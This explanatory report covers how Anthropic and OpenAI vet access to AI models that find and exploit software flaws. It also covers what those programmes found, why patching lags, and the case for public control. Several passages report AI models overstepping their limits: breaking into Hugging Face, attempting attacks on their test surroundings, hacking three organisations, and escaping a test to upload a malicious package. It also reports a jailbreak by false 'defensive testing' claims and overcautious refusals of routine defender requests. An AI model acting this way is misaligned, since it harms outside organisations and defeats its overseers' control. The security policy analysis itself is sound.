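# Public alternatives to company control over access to frontier AI security tools

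## What are frontier AI security tools, and what does it mean to control access to them?

Frontier AI security tools are general-purpose AI models, or versions of them tuned for security work, that can find flaws in a program's code and write code that exploits them. Two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, make the best-known ones. Both control access by blocking the most dangerous security functions in the models they sell to the public and opening those functions to customers they have approved. Under a public alternative, a body such as a government agency, a state-funded research institute or an international organisation would take over some part of the decision about who gets access, or would supply the tools itself.

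### The life of a software flaw

OpenBSD is an operating system with a reputation for strong security, and many firewalls run on it. In 1998 its developers added a standard feature to the code that handles TCP, the protocol by which computers send each other data in numbered packets. The feature lets a receiving computer report which stretches of data have arrived, so the sender resends only the missing ones. OpenBSD keeps a list of the missing stretches.

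*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two mistakes in the TCP code. The code checked that the end of a reported stretch was plausible but never checked the start. It also tried to write to a memory location that no longer existed if one message both deleted the only gap in the list and triggered the addition of a new one. That combination should be impossible, because the start of the stretch would have to be below one number and above a larger one. But TCP's counters are 32-bit integers that wrap around, so an attacker could choose a start about two billion away from the real data and make the subtraction used to compare the numbers overflow. Both tests then came out true, and the machine crashed.

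A mistake like this, which an outsider can use to cause harm, is called a vulnerability. It is a zero-day vulnerability as long as the software's makers do not know about it. The message that triggers the crash is an exploit. This exploit only crashes the machine, but others let an attacker read data or run commands, and the worst give the attacker "root", or complete control of the computer.

A finder with good intentions reports the flaw privately to the maintainers, the people who look after the code, and keeps it secret until they have had time to fix it. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure. Anthropic, where Carlini and colleagues work, has professional reviewers confirm its most severe findings before reporting them, then waits up to 90 plus 45 days from the report before publishing the details. The maintainers write a patch, a small change that removes the flaw. OpenBSD's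 maintainers had done so by 7 April 2026, when Anthropic made the story public.

Everyone who runs OpenBSD still has to install the patch. Until they do, the flaw is an N-day, a publicly known vulnerability that has a patch but can still be exploited on machines whose owners haven't installed it. Carlini and colleagues consider this period in some ways more dangerous than the one before disclosure, because the patch shows attackers where to look.

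### What a frontier model changes

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model released only to selected organisations under a programme named Project Glasswing, found the flaw. The researchers put the program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain a flaw. They then set separate copies of the model to work on separate files, starting with the highest-rated, with little more instruction than to find a vulnerability. Each copy read code, ran the program to test its guesses and wrote a report, and a final copy judged whether the reported flaw was real and important. A thousand runs over OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, though nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

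FFmpeg, a library that many programs use to decode video, had already had about as much automated testing as any software gets. Testers feed it millions of randomly generated files and watch for crashes, a technique called fuzzing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that such tools ran one faulty line five million times without catching the problem, which had been in the code for 16 years. Only a very unusual video triggers the flaw. The decoder divides each frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice each block of the picture belongs to, with the value 65,535 meaning "not yet assigned". Real frames have a handful of slices. If an attacker builds a frame with 65,536 of them, one slice is numbered 65,535, and the decoder treats an empty position as a neighbour and writes outside its memory. A random file is unlikely to contain such a frame, but a reader who understands the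 code can work out how to build one. Carlini and colleagues do not rate the flaw critical and think a working attack would be hard to build.

Mythos Preview found flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, and then combined them. A single kernel flaw often lets an attacker do only one forbidden thing, such as read or overwrite a piece of memory. Linux also shuffles where its code and data sit, so an attacker who can overwrite memory does not know what he is overwriting. The model used one flaw to learn the layout and another to write in the right place. In nearly a dozen cases, it chained two, three or four flaws to give an ordinary user's account root access, which is full control of the machine. Several thousand scans also found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the model could not turn any of them into a working remote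 attack.

The largest jump was in exploit writing. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When the team repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it did so 181 times. Anthropic staff with no security training asked the model for a way to take over a machine remotely and found a finished exploit the next morning. The company says it did not train the model for any of this and attributes the skill to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If that is right, the question of access will come up again with every strong general model, whether or not its maker set out to build a security tool.

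All of this comes from Anthropic's account of its own product. Outsiders can check the flaws that now have patches, but in April those were fewer than 1% of what Anthropic said it had found. For the rest, it published cryptographic fingerprints of its reports, which will later prove that it had the reports but don't yet let outsiders judge their quality. Contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases, which is reassuring about those reports but may not hold for the others.

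### Where capability stands in late 2026

OpenAI grades its models under a document called the Preparedness Framework, whose highest cyber grade is Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough:

- the model can find zero-day flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real critical systems and build working exploits for them, with no human help;
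- the model can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, from start to finish, when someone gives it only a broad goal.

That post, published on 7 August, said OpenAI could not rule out that its forthcoming model, Astra, had reached this level. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that it had, and GPT-6 Astra became the first model to carry the designation. It had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because those flaws might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. During that test, Astra found and used two zero-days it had not been asked to find. Working with experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI assigned the designation using its own scale, and other companies do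 not have to use the same terms for the same ability.

Within about two months, on 5 November, OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of approved customers. It is a version of Astra trained for security research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that it scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit a given flaw in a remote target, compared with 32.1% for its predecessor. The model also found 81 flaws in Firefox that earlier AI testing had missed, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated all of them as high severity.

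The Linux kernel again gives the best sense of scale. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes a run in mid-October. One group of AI agents picked out the 7% of the kernel's code that an ordinary user can reach and that matters for security. A second group returned 2,308 suspected flaws within 12 hours. Other agents reproduced 1,724 of them, and another group wrote exploits that gave root access through 948 distinct flaws, each with a proposed patch. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,280 per exploited flaw. In an earlier run, human reviewers found that 20 of the 200 exploits agents claimed had reached root through a different zero-day from the one assigned.

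PCQuest's *From Firefox to Linux* points out that an attacker needs some access to a machine before any of these 948 flaws is of use. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* counts 588 of them as previously unknown, so more than a third were already known. When the ten-day exercise ended, 61 of the flaws had patches in the main version of Linux. Finding flaws now takes little effort, but later stages, such as patching, have not sped up to match. Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that its partners had found many flaws but had not yet reduced the overall risk enough.

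Anthropic's newest model for selected partners is Claude Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to strengthen protections against unauthorised hacking. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay in January.

### Why developers restrict a tool that defenders need

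Defenders and attackers both have to find a flaw before they can repair or use it, so they do the same work up to that point. Allowing the search but forbidding exploits would also hinder defenders, who write exploits to learn which flaws matter. Carlini and colleagues describe a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, that looked harmless because a standard protection should have stopped any attack. The model's working exploit showed that the protection did not cover that piece of code. Work on known flaws can also serve both sides. Mythos Preview chose 40 flaws that looked exploitable from a list of 100 known Linux flaws and wrote working attacks for more than half of the 40. Those results could help defenders decide what to patch first or help criminals choose which flaws to exploit.

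The wording of a request does not reveal the user's intent either. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent to target about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity* that the operators told the model it was doing defensive testing, and that it then carried out an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. They add that attacks seen so far have mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, and that good basic security still stops them.

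Developers use several layers of safeguards, one of which is training the model to refuse. OpenAI reports that Astra turned down 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, which leaves about one in twelve for the other layers to catch. Safeguard classifiers, separate programs that monitor the model's inputs and outputs, block some of the remainder, but they also block honest users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates. Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's model for the general public, refused even a simple request to log in to a rented cloud server, according to TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5.2 scova più bug*. Anthropic says the next version makes about 60% fewer needless cyber blocks.

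A classifier cannot identify the user, so the companies vet people. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* lists OpenAI's requirements: identity checks, account security, monitoring, limits on permitted uses and signed legal statements, with hardware keys for individual accounts from September. Approved users often get the same model with fewer restrictions. TecnoAndroid explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share one base model, but that on Fable the system sends high-risk security requests to an older, weaker model.

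Vetting customers does not stop a model from overstepping its instructions while an honest customer is using it. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested with reduced safeguards broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then built tests that gave a model the chance to attack its surroundings instead of doing its task. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack in 56% of the tests, and Astra did in none. Whoever runs such a model therefore has to contain it as well as choose its users.

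### Four things "access" can mean

A government that asks for "access" to one of these models may want any of four things, and they carry quite different risks.

Evaluation access lets an organisation test a model to judge what it can do and how dangerous it is. OpenAI said in August that it would have government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra. Testers often need the safeguards turned off to measure the model's full ability, so they see it at its most dangerous, but they aren't permitted to use it for other work, such as repairing a power company's software.

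Defensive-use access lets an organization such as a bank, water company or software firm find and fix vulnerabilities in the systems it is responsible for. Thousands of organizations may apply, and each approval creates more accounts that a thief could steal or an insider could abuse.

Some defenders don't need access to the model because they can receive reports of the flaws it finds. In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that scans open-source projects with its strongest models. By early November, the Linux maintainers had received 304 critical findings from OpenAI, with proposed patches. Recipients of such reports cannot use the model against other people's systems. However, the AI developer chooses what to scan, and a volunteer who receives forty new reports may feel more burdened than helped.

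Holding a model's weights, the trained numbers that make it up, is the most complete form of access. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards without permission, and nobody can take the weights back. Access through a company's servers, by contrast, can end overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how an American government order in June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two models for all customers worldwide. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their weights secret, while makers of open-weight models, such as the Chinese company Moonshot AI, publish theirs. But Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3 was well behind the best closed models at writing exploits in a joint British and American test in July.

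### What would make control public

"Public" is as slippery a word as "access". Whether an arrangement deserves it depends on five questions:

1. Who sets the criteria for getting access?
2. Who applies them to each applicant?
3. Who runs the model?
4. Who pays?
5. To whom does the decision-maker answer?

In this report, control over access serves the public interest to the extent that the bodies exercising it act for the public and are accountable to it. The companies do not reject such control outright. Anthropic wrote in April that an independent body that brings together public and private organisations might eventually be the right place for large security projects of this kind.

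Suppose a state-funded hospital wants to check the software behind its patient records and infusion pumps for security flaws. The health ministry has published a rule that hospitals qualify for access. A national cyber agency approves the application after confirming that the hospital has staff who can handle the findings and a plan for installing patches. The agency answers to parliament, and hospitals it turns down can appeal. Anthropic runs the model on its own service. The hospital pays from its tax-funded budget. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens.

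Four of the answers are public bodies and one is a private company, but that company has considerable control. It can raise the price or withdraw the model, and if its classifier stops the scan, the agency can't restart it.

If the same hospital applied directly to the company with the same budget, taxpayers would still pay, but the company would write the criteria, judge the application and run the model. If the company refused, the hospital could ask it to reconsider or try a competitor.

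## How do AI companies decide who may use these tools?

In April 2026 Anthropic picked the organisations that could use its strongest model. By October it had an application form with published requirements, and OpenAI had a similar scheme. Each company writes the criteria, judges the applicants and runs the model, though the US government helps review applicants for Anthropic's least restricted tier.

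### From a chosen group to an application form

Project Glasswing began on 7 April 2026. Anthropic named eleven partners, all based in the United States: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, which pay for running the model. It also gave $4 million in cash to open-source groups, with $2.5 million going through the Linux Foundation to two security projects, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

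On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including some in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says they were chosen because a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That test favours suppliers, since a firm whose software runs in a thousand hospitals might pass it but a single hospital would not.

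Outsiders can't check how well the members meet the test, because Anthropic declined to name them or their countries. IDM's *Anthropic Expands AI Cyber Defence Program to ANZ* cites a Financial Times list of 14 countries, including Australia, India, Japan, France and Germany. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites the newspaper's report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access.

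Anthropic also wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need tools this strong. It could not pick that many by hand, so in August it began to share the model's results more widely than the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) justifies this on the grounds that most of the danger arises when users can instruct the model and steer it towards harm.

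Customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can have Mythos 5 scan their code through a product named Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws, each with severity and confidence ratings and a suggested fix, but they cannot use the scan to ask Mythos for an exploit. A person must approve every patch. Anthropic also began working with security companies to build the model into their products on the same principle. It set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security work.

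On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which gave vetted security teams its ordinary models with fewer blocks. Glasswing members moved into the top tier of the merged programme. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), they did not need fresh approval for the models they already used.

### Applying to Anthropic

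The merged programme has three tiers. The table follows the company's guide for applicants, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether suspected flaws are real | Authorised break-in tests and exploit writing | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
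| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

The state-funded hospital that wants to check its patient records and infusion pumps belongs in Defense Access, because running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organisation for the top tier. An administrator of its Claude account files one application with the hospital's legal name, address and registration number, and describes what its security team does. The hospital also declares that staff log in with more than a password and that it replaces its API keys, the codes its programs use to reach the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December, the login method must also resist phishing, and long-lived keys will no longer qualify. If Anthropic approves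 the hospital, the administrator still has to assign access to particular staff.

An individual, such as a researcher who finds bugs for rewards, shows a passport or other photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Defense Access includes the Mythos models, so a lone researcher can now apply to use a family of models that Anthropic gave to only about 50 organisations in April, though with more safeguards than before.

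If the hospital wants its own staff to attack its network as a test, it needs Red Team Access, for which Anthropic requires more evidence. The hospital must document its security programme, for instance with a current certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for information security. It must name the testing team and its leader, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also prove its skill with professional certificates, public research or a redacted report of an earlier test. Because it operates critical infrastructure, the hospital would also submit its listing in the official register for its sector.

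A specialist testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Every organisation in this tier declares that it runs background checks and that it controls which outside systems its machines can contact.

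For Specialized Access, an applicant must show that it has authority to test systems such as power grids, flight systems or the networks banks use to pay each other. It must also list the work it cannot do in the Red Team tier. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. The guide does not specify which agency takes part or whether it can veto an applicant. A power company outside the US must therefore pass a review involving a foreign government.

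By default, everyone in the programme must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can watch for misuse. The hospital's data could include details of flaws it has not yet fixed. Organisations that already have an exemption for Anthropic's strongest models can keep that exemption for internal work. Anthropic also plans to let eligible customers store the data in cloud systems they control.

A small hospital may have nobody to run such tests. It can hire a firm, but the firm needs a separate approval before it uses Claude for clients. In this arrangement, which Anthropic calls a managed service, the firm's staff operate the model, review its output, and give the hospital only the finished work. Customers who buy Claude through another company's cloud must also be vetted. Google, a launch partner of Glasswing, sells Claude through its cloud service, but its customers still apply to Anthropic.

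Applicants whom Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days. An earlier version of Anthropic's help pages had an "Appeals" section, which said the company expected to decline some eligible applicants by mistake. The current guide describes no appeal to anyone outside the company. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at any time "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Anthropic writes those policies and decides whether a customer has broken them.

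What the model will do depends heavily on the user's tier. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten multi-stage attack exercises, five times each, under the settings for different tiers. Help Net Security reports that without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first message. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, or 68%.

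With no safeguards, the success rate was 67.6%, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). On this kind of exercise, the classifiers therefore block nothing once an organisation has Red Team Access, and safety depends on approving the right people and monitoring what they do. Anthropic still blocks some acts in that tier, such as deploying ransomware. The company ran this test itself, and it used an Opus model, not one of the Mythos models it considers strongest at security work.

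### Applying to OpenAI

OpenAI opened its scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 with automated identity checks. In April it added more tiers for people willing to prove they work as defenders, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports. The scheme now controls access to Daybreak, OpenAI's suite of security products. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools* dates Daybreak's launch to May, while TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* dates it to June. In August OpenAI introduced a Daybreak Blue tier for everyday defensive work and a Daybreak Red tier for break-in tests, exploit writing and similar tasks.

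Individuals, companies and governments apply by separate routes. Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and register a physical security key. OpenAI gave existing individual users until 1 October to meet these requirements or lose access.

The hospital would apply as an organisation. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* sets out the steps:

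1. The hospital fills in a form about its work.
2. Persona, an outside verification service, emails the hospital's contact to confirm its details.
3. OpenAI checks whether the hospital is eligible and suitable, and tells it which tier and models it may use.
4. The hospital's administrator turns access on for chosen staff or projects, because approval alone changes nothing.

For Daybreak Red, the hospital would also have to route all logins through a single system. GPT-6 Cyber, the most restricted model, needs another approval, and by default programs can reach it only from internet addresses the customer has registered. According to CNA, OpenAI said on 5 November that it would open the model to all Red customers over the coming weeks. At the end of the month, OpenAI still required the separate approval.

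OpenAI says it weighs identity and trust, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A large software supplier can easily make a case on the last criterion. A hospital would struggle to predict how OpenAI would judge it, whereas it can at least learn from Anthropic's list which documents to collect. Buying a contract does not guarantee access, and OpenAI's guides give no target review times or seat limits. They also describe no government role in judging applicants.

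The companies differ more sharply over which models an ordinary defender gets. Anthropic includes Mythos in its lowest tier, with stricter safeguards. OpenAI reserves its specialised security models for organisations with Red approval, and loosens the safeguards on its newest general models only for them. A hospital with Blue alone gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, for example, but has the same safeguards as any other customer on GPT-6 Astra. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays a TechCrunch report that some researchers think Blue leaves them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

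The companies also decide who gets the tools cheaply. On 3 September OpenAI announced a $1 billion commitment, which its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* describes as subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships. It is for water and electricity suppliers, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source projects, starting in the United States. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) reports that the $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products, which the company wants customers to use within six months.

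The offer may cost OpenAI well under $1 billion, since the company pays only for the computing and support behind each credit. A water company also can't use credits to hire an engineer to install patches. Even so, the offer is a thousand times larger than OpenAI's previous one, which gave up to $1 million in credits and help to states and utilities after attacks on American water systems. OpenAI is also running a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which helps thousands of American public organisations share warnings and respond to attacks. The pilot includes training in checking findings and coordinating repairs, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many organisations are taking part.

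OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* warns that applying guarantees neither money nor access to a model. When OpenAI made the $1 billion commitment, Daybreak had thousands of users in 2,000 approved "organizations and workspaces". One organisation can have several workspaces, so the number of organisations may be smaller. Even 2,000 is far below the hundreds of thousands of organisations and people that Anthropic expects to need such tools.

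### What the programmes have found

Anthropic says the Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found about 5,500 more between April and October. More than 33,000 of the flaws in the two groups combined are rated high or critical.

The partners' figure comes from a survey. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that only 33 organisations supplied data, and ETV Bharat adds that they sorted their findings in different ways. Anthropic expects the true total to be at least five times higher. Glasswing had about 200 members by June, so assuming that non-respondents found as much as respondents gives a multiple of roughly five or six. That assumption is too generous if the heaviest users were also the most likely to reply.

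Punto Informatico reports just over 9,300 patches so far, about 7% of the total. The percentage is rough because one patch can fix several flaws and some organisations may not have counted their patches.

A few partners have given their own figures. In May Anthropic reported that Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's traffic infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier.

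The open-source findings are easier to follow, because Anthropic publishes a running count. On 2 November it stood as follows:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws that the models reported | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms Anthropic engaged confirmed 94% of what they reviewed. But Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without that review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings, and it warns that these reports may include false alarms. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, "confirmed" includes duplicates and real flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix, and "patched" means that a fix has appeared since the report. The patched count doesn't measure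 how many users have installed the fix.

The models are more accurate at identifying real flaws than at rating their severity. By 22 May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They confirmed 91% as real but only 62% as high or critical. The severity result is weaker than the 89% agreement that Anthropic reported in April from 198 reports.

VulnCheck, a company that tracks software vulnerabilities, made an early attempt to check the results against public records. It found 75 CVE entries that mentioned Anthropic, of which 40 credited its researchers and one explicitly named Glasswing. Coordinated disclosure delays public records. By November, maintainers and others had issued 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub security advisories for Anthropic's findings. VulnCheck also found several patches that seemed to predate Anthropic's reports. Someone else may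 have found those flaws first, so they might not all have stayed hidden without the model.

OpenAI's own researchers produced its best-known results, the 81 Firefox flaws and the 948 Linux exploits, so these show what experts can do with the model rather than what Daybreak customers have achieved. Accounts of the repairs also conflict. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reports that the owners had patched all these flaws by 5 November. That is hard to reconcile with other coverage, which counted 61 Linux patches at the end of the exercise, or with CNA's statement that Mozilla had only begun to release fixes.

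### Why repair lags behind discovery

By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 open-source flaws and knew of 97 patches, according to figures passed on to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By 2 November, the share with known patches had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one had tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460. The comparison is approximate because Anthropic removed many duplicates from its November totals.

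In May Anthropic said to expect a low count at first because many reports were still within the 90-day disclosure period and some projects fix flaws without announcing it. The disclosure period is now a much weaker explanation. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws reported by 22 May, most of those flaws would still be open more than five months later, unless a large share of them were duplicates.

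The delay starts before a maintainer hears of a flaw. A reviewer has to reproduce it, judge its severity, check whether a fix already exists and write a report the maintainer can use. By November, outside firms had done this for about one in six of the suspected flaws. Anthropic says it and its contractors have confirmed many more flaws than they have had the capacity to report. Skipping the review gets reports out sooner but leaves the checking to the maintainer.

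Many maintainers are volunteers, and careless users of other AI tools were already flooding them with worthless bug reports. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* describes a policy of trying to agree on a manageable pace before sending a project a large number of findings. The company also includes a draft patch when it has one, but the maintainer must still check that it works and breaks nothing else.

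Companies can patch flaws faster in code they own. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the faster pace largely to these companies fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and private disclosure. Wider access should therefore help most where the user owns the software and has staff to repair it. A hospital that finds a flaw in a program it wrote can start on a fix the same day, but if the flaw is in a supplier's infusion pump, the hospital can only report it, restrict network access to the pump and wait for the supplier's patch.

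## What is the case for and against leaving the decision to the companies?

The argument for company control starts from the situation in April 2026, when Anthropic had a model that it thought too dangerous to sell to everyone. It could release the model anyway, keep it from all outsiders, or give it to selected defenders so they could start on repairs. No public body had the staff, legal powers and procedures to make that choice instead.

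Britain came closest to having a public body that could make the decision. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £100 million of public money, and had tested at least 16 models. But its job was to test models, and it would have been new to deciding which foreign hospitals and power companies should get an account. The European Union's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, had over 125 staff but had struggled the previous autumn to fill senior posts because of rigid pay scales and months-long hiring. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began only on 2 August, almost four months after Project Glasswing. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* puts the team that started this work at 36 people.

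Spending months setting up such a body would have used up the defenders' head start. LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, reports that the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told the European Parliament in May that other models would soon have similar abilities. Scorah and Petras (2026), in *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, criticise how Anthropic chose its partners, but they call its decision to warn others laudable and think more than one rival would probably have just released the model.

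The developer is also well placed to supervise users after it approves them. It trained the model, it sees which requests the classifiers flag, and it can close an account at once. Some enforcement is automatic. For example, an organisation that gives Red Team accounts to more people than Anthropic allows loses access in every workspace until it is back under the limit. A ministry would have to ask the company for the logs and then ask it to cut off the customer's access.

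This supervision has gaps, because the company has less to inspect when customers are exempt from data retention, and a developer doesn't always know what its model will do. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had hacked three organisations. The Next Web reports that Mythos 5 reached the open internet during a badly configured test and uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

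The argument's larger weakness is that it supports only part of the companies' present role. Technical knowledge and the ability to cut off access quickly are good reasons for the developer to run the model and watch for abuse, but much weaker reasons for it to set the criteria for access or hear complaints from applicants it rejects. A bank can freeze a stolen card within minutes even though a legislature wrote the rules on who may open an account.

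### Commercial interest

Anthropic and OpenAI sell other products to many of the organisations they vet, so they have a reason to favour good customers. In CPO Magazine's view, Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June partly to position itself in the corporate security market. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* mentions a suspicion that the caution in April was partly marketing. Scorah and Petras object that the launch partners stand to profit from AI development that nobody checks.

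These critics infer bias from motive, but none names an applicant that Anthropic turned away for commercial reasons. The first partners also make the operating systems, browsers and cloud services that nearly everyone depends on, so an impartial official would probably have picked many of the same firms. When Microsoft or the Linux developers fix a flaw, a hospital that never applied for access gets the patch too. A company that wants sales also has a reason to admit more customers, which counters any wish to keep the group small.

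Outsiders cannot settle the matter because they cannot compare the organisations the companies accepted with those they refused. Justin Beals, head of the security start-up Strike Graph, told SiliconANGLE that "opacity is not a security strategy". He added that approved organisations become attractive targets and that he wanted continuous checks on them. The partners also feared becoming targets, which is a fair reason not to publish their names, but an auditor bound to secrecy could still read the lists of accepted and refused organisations.

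The tiers that Anthropic published in October reduce the room for favouritism but don't remove it. A small testing firm can now point to the same requirements as a large one, but Anthropic warns in its guide that meeting them does not guarantee approval, and the public still cannot see who was approved.

### Europe's wait for Mythos

People outside the companies have no vote on the rules, as European governments found in the spring. In the week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about the model. Only Germany's, the BSI, confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model. A spokesman for the Dutch agency said the impact of the flaws was hard to verify without technical details, according to Gizmodo's *European Cyber Agencies Feel Left Out of Anthropic's Spooky AI Party*. The British institute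 had meanwhile tested the model, and Britain's AI minister said the government had already acted on the results. The other Europeans could therefore neither evaluate the model nor use it to repair flaws, and had to plan their defences around Anthropic's description of its own product.

Laura Caroli, who worked on drafting the AI Act, told Politico that European law gave the EU no power over Anthropic because the company had not put Mythos on the market. By restricting the model, Anthropic also avoided the obligations that a public release would have triggered. The Decoder notes that this reading can be challenged because EU guidelines count even internal use of a model as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a service in the EU or affects people's rights there.

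In May, Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice, and 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups called for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to get access. OpenAI took the opportunity to offer the European Commission a model of its own, in a letter from George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led its talks.

In late May, Anthropic proposed giving ENISA access, and on 1 June Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) described the agency as about to join Glasswing. Reports the next day that it already had access were premature. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) describes months of wrangling over the kind of access ENISA would get, made harder by American restrictions on foreign users in June. The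 Commission did not confirm that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 until 10 September. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* adds that ENISA may use it only for defence and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1.

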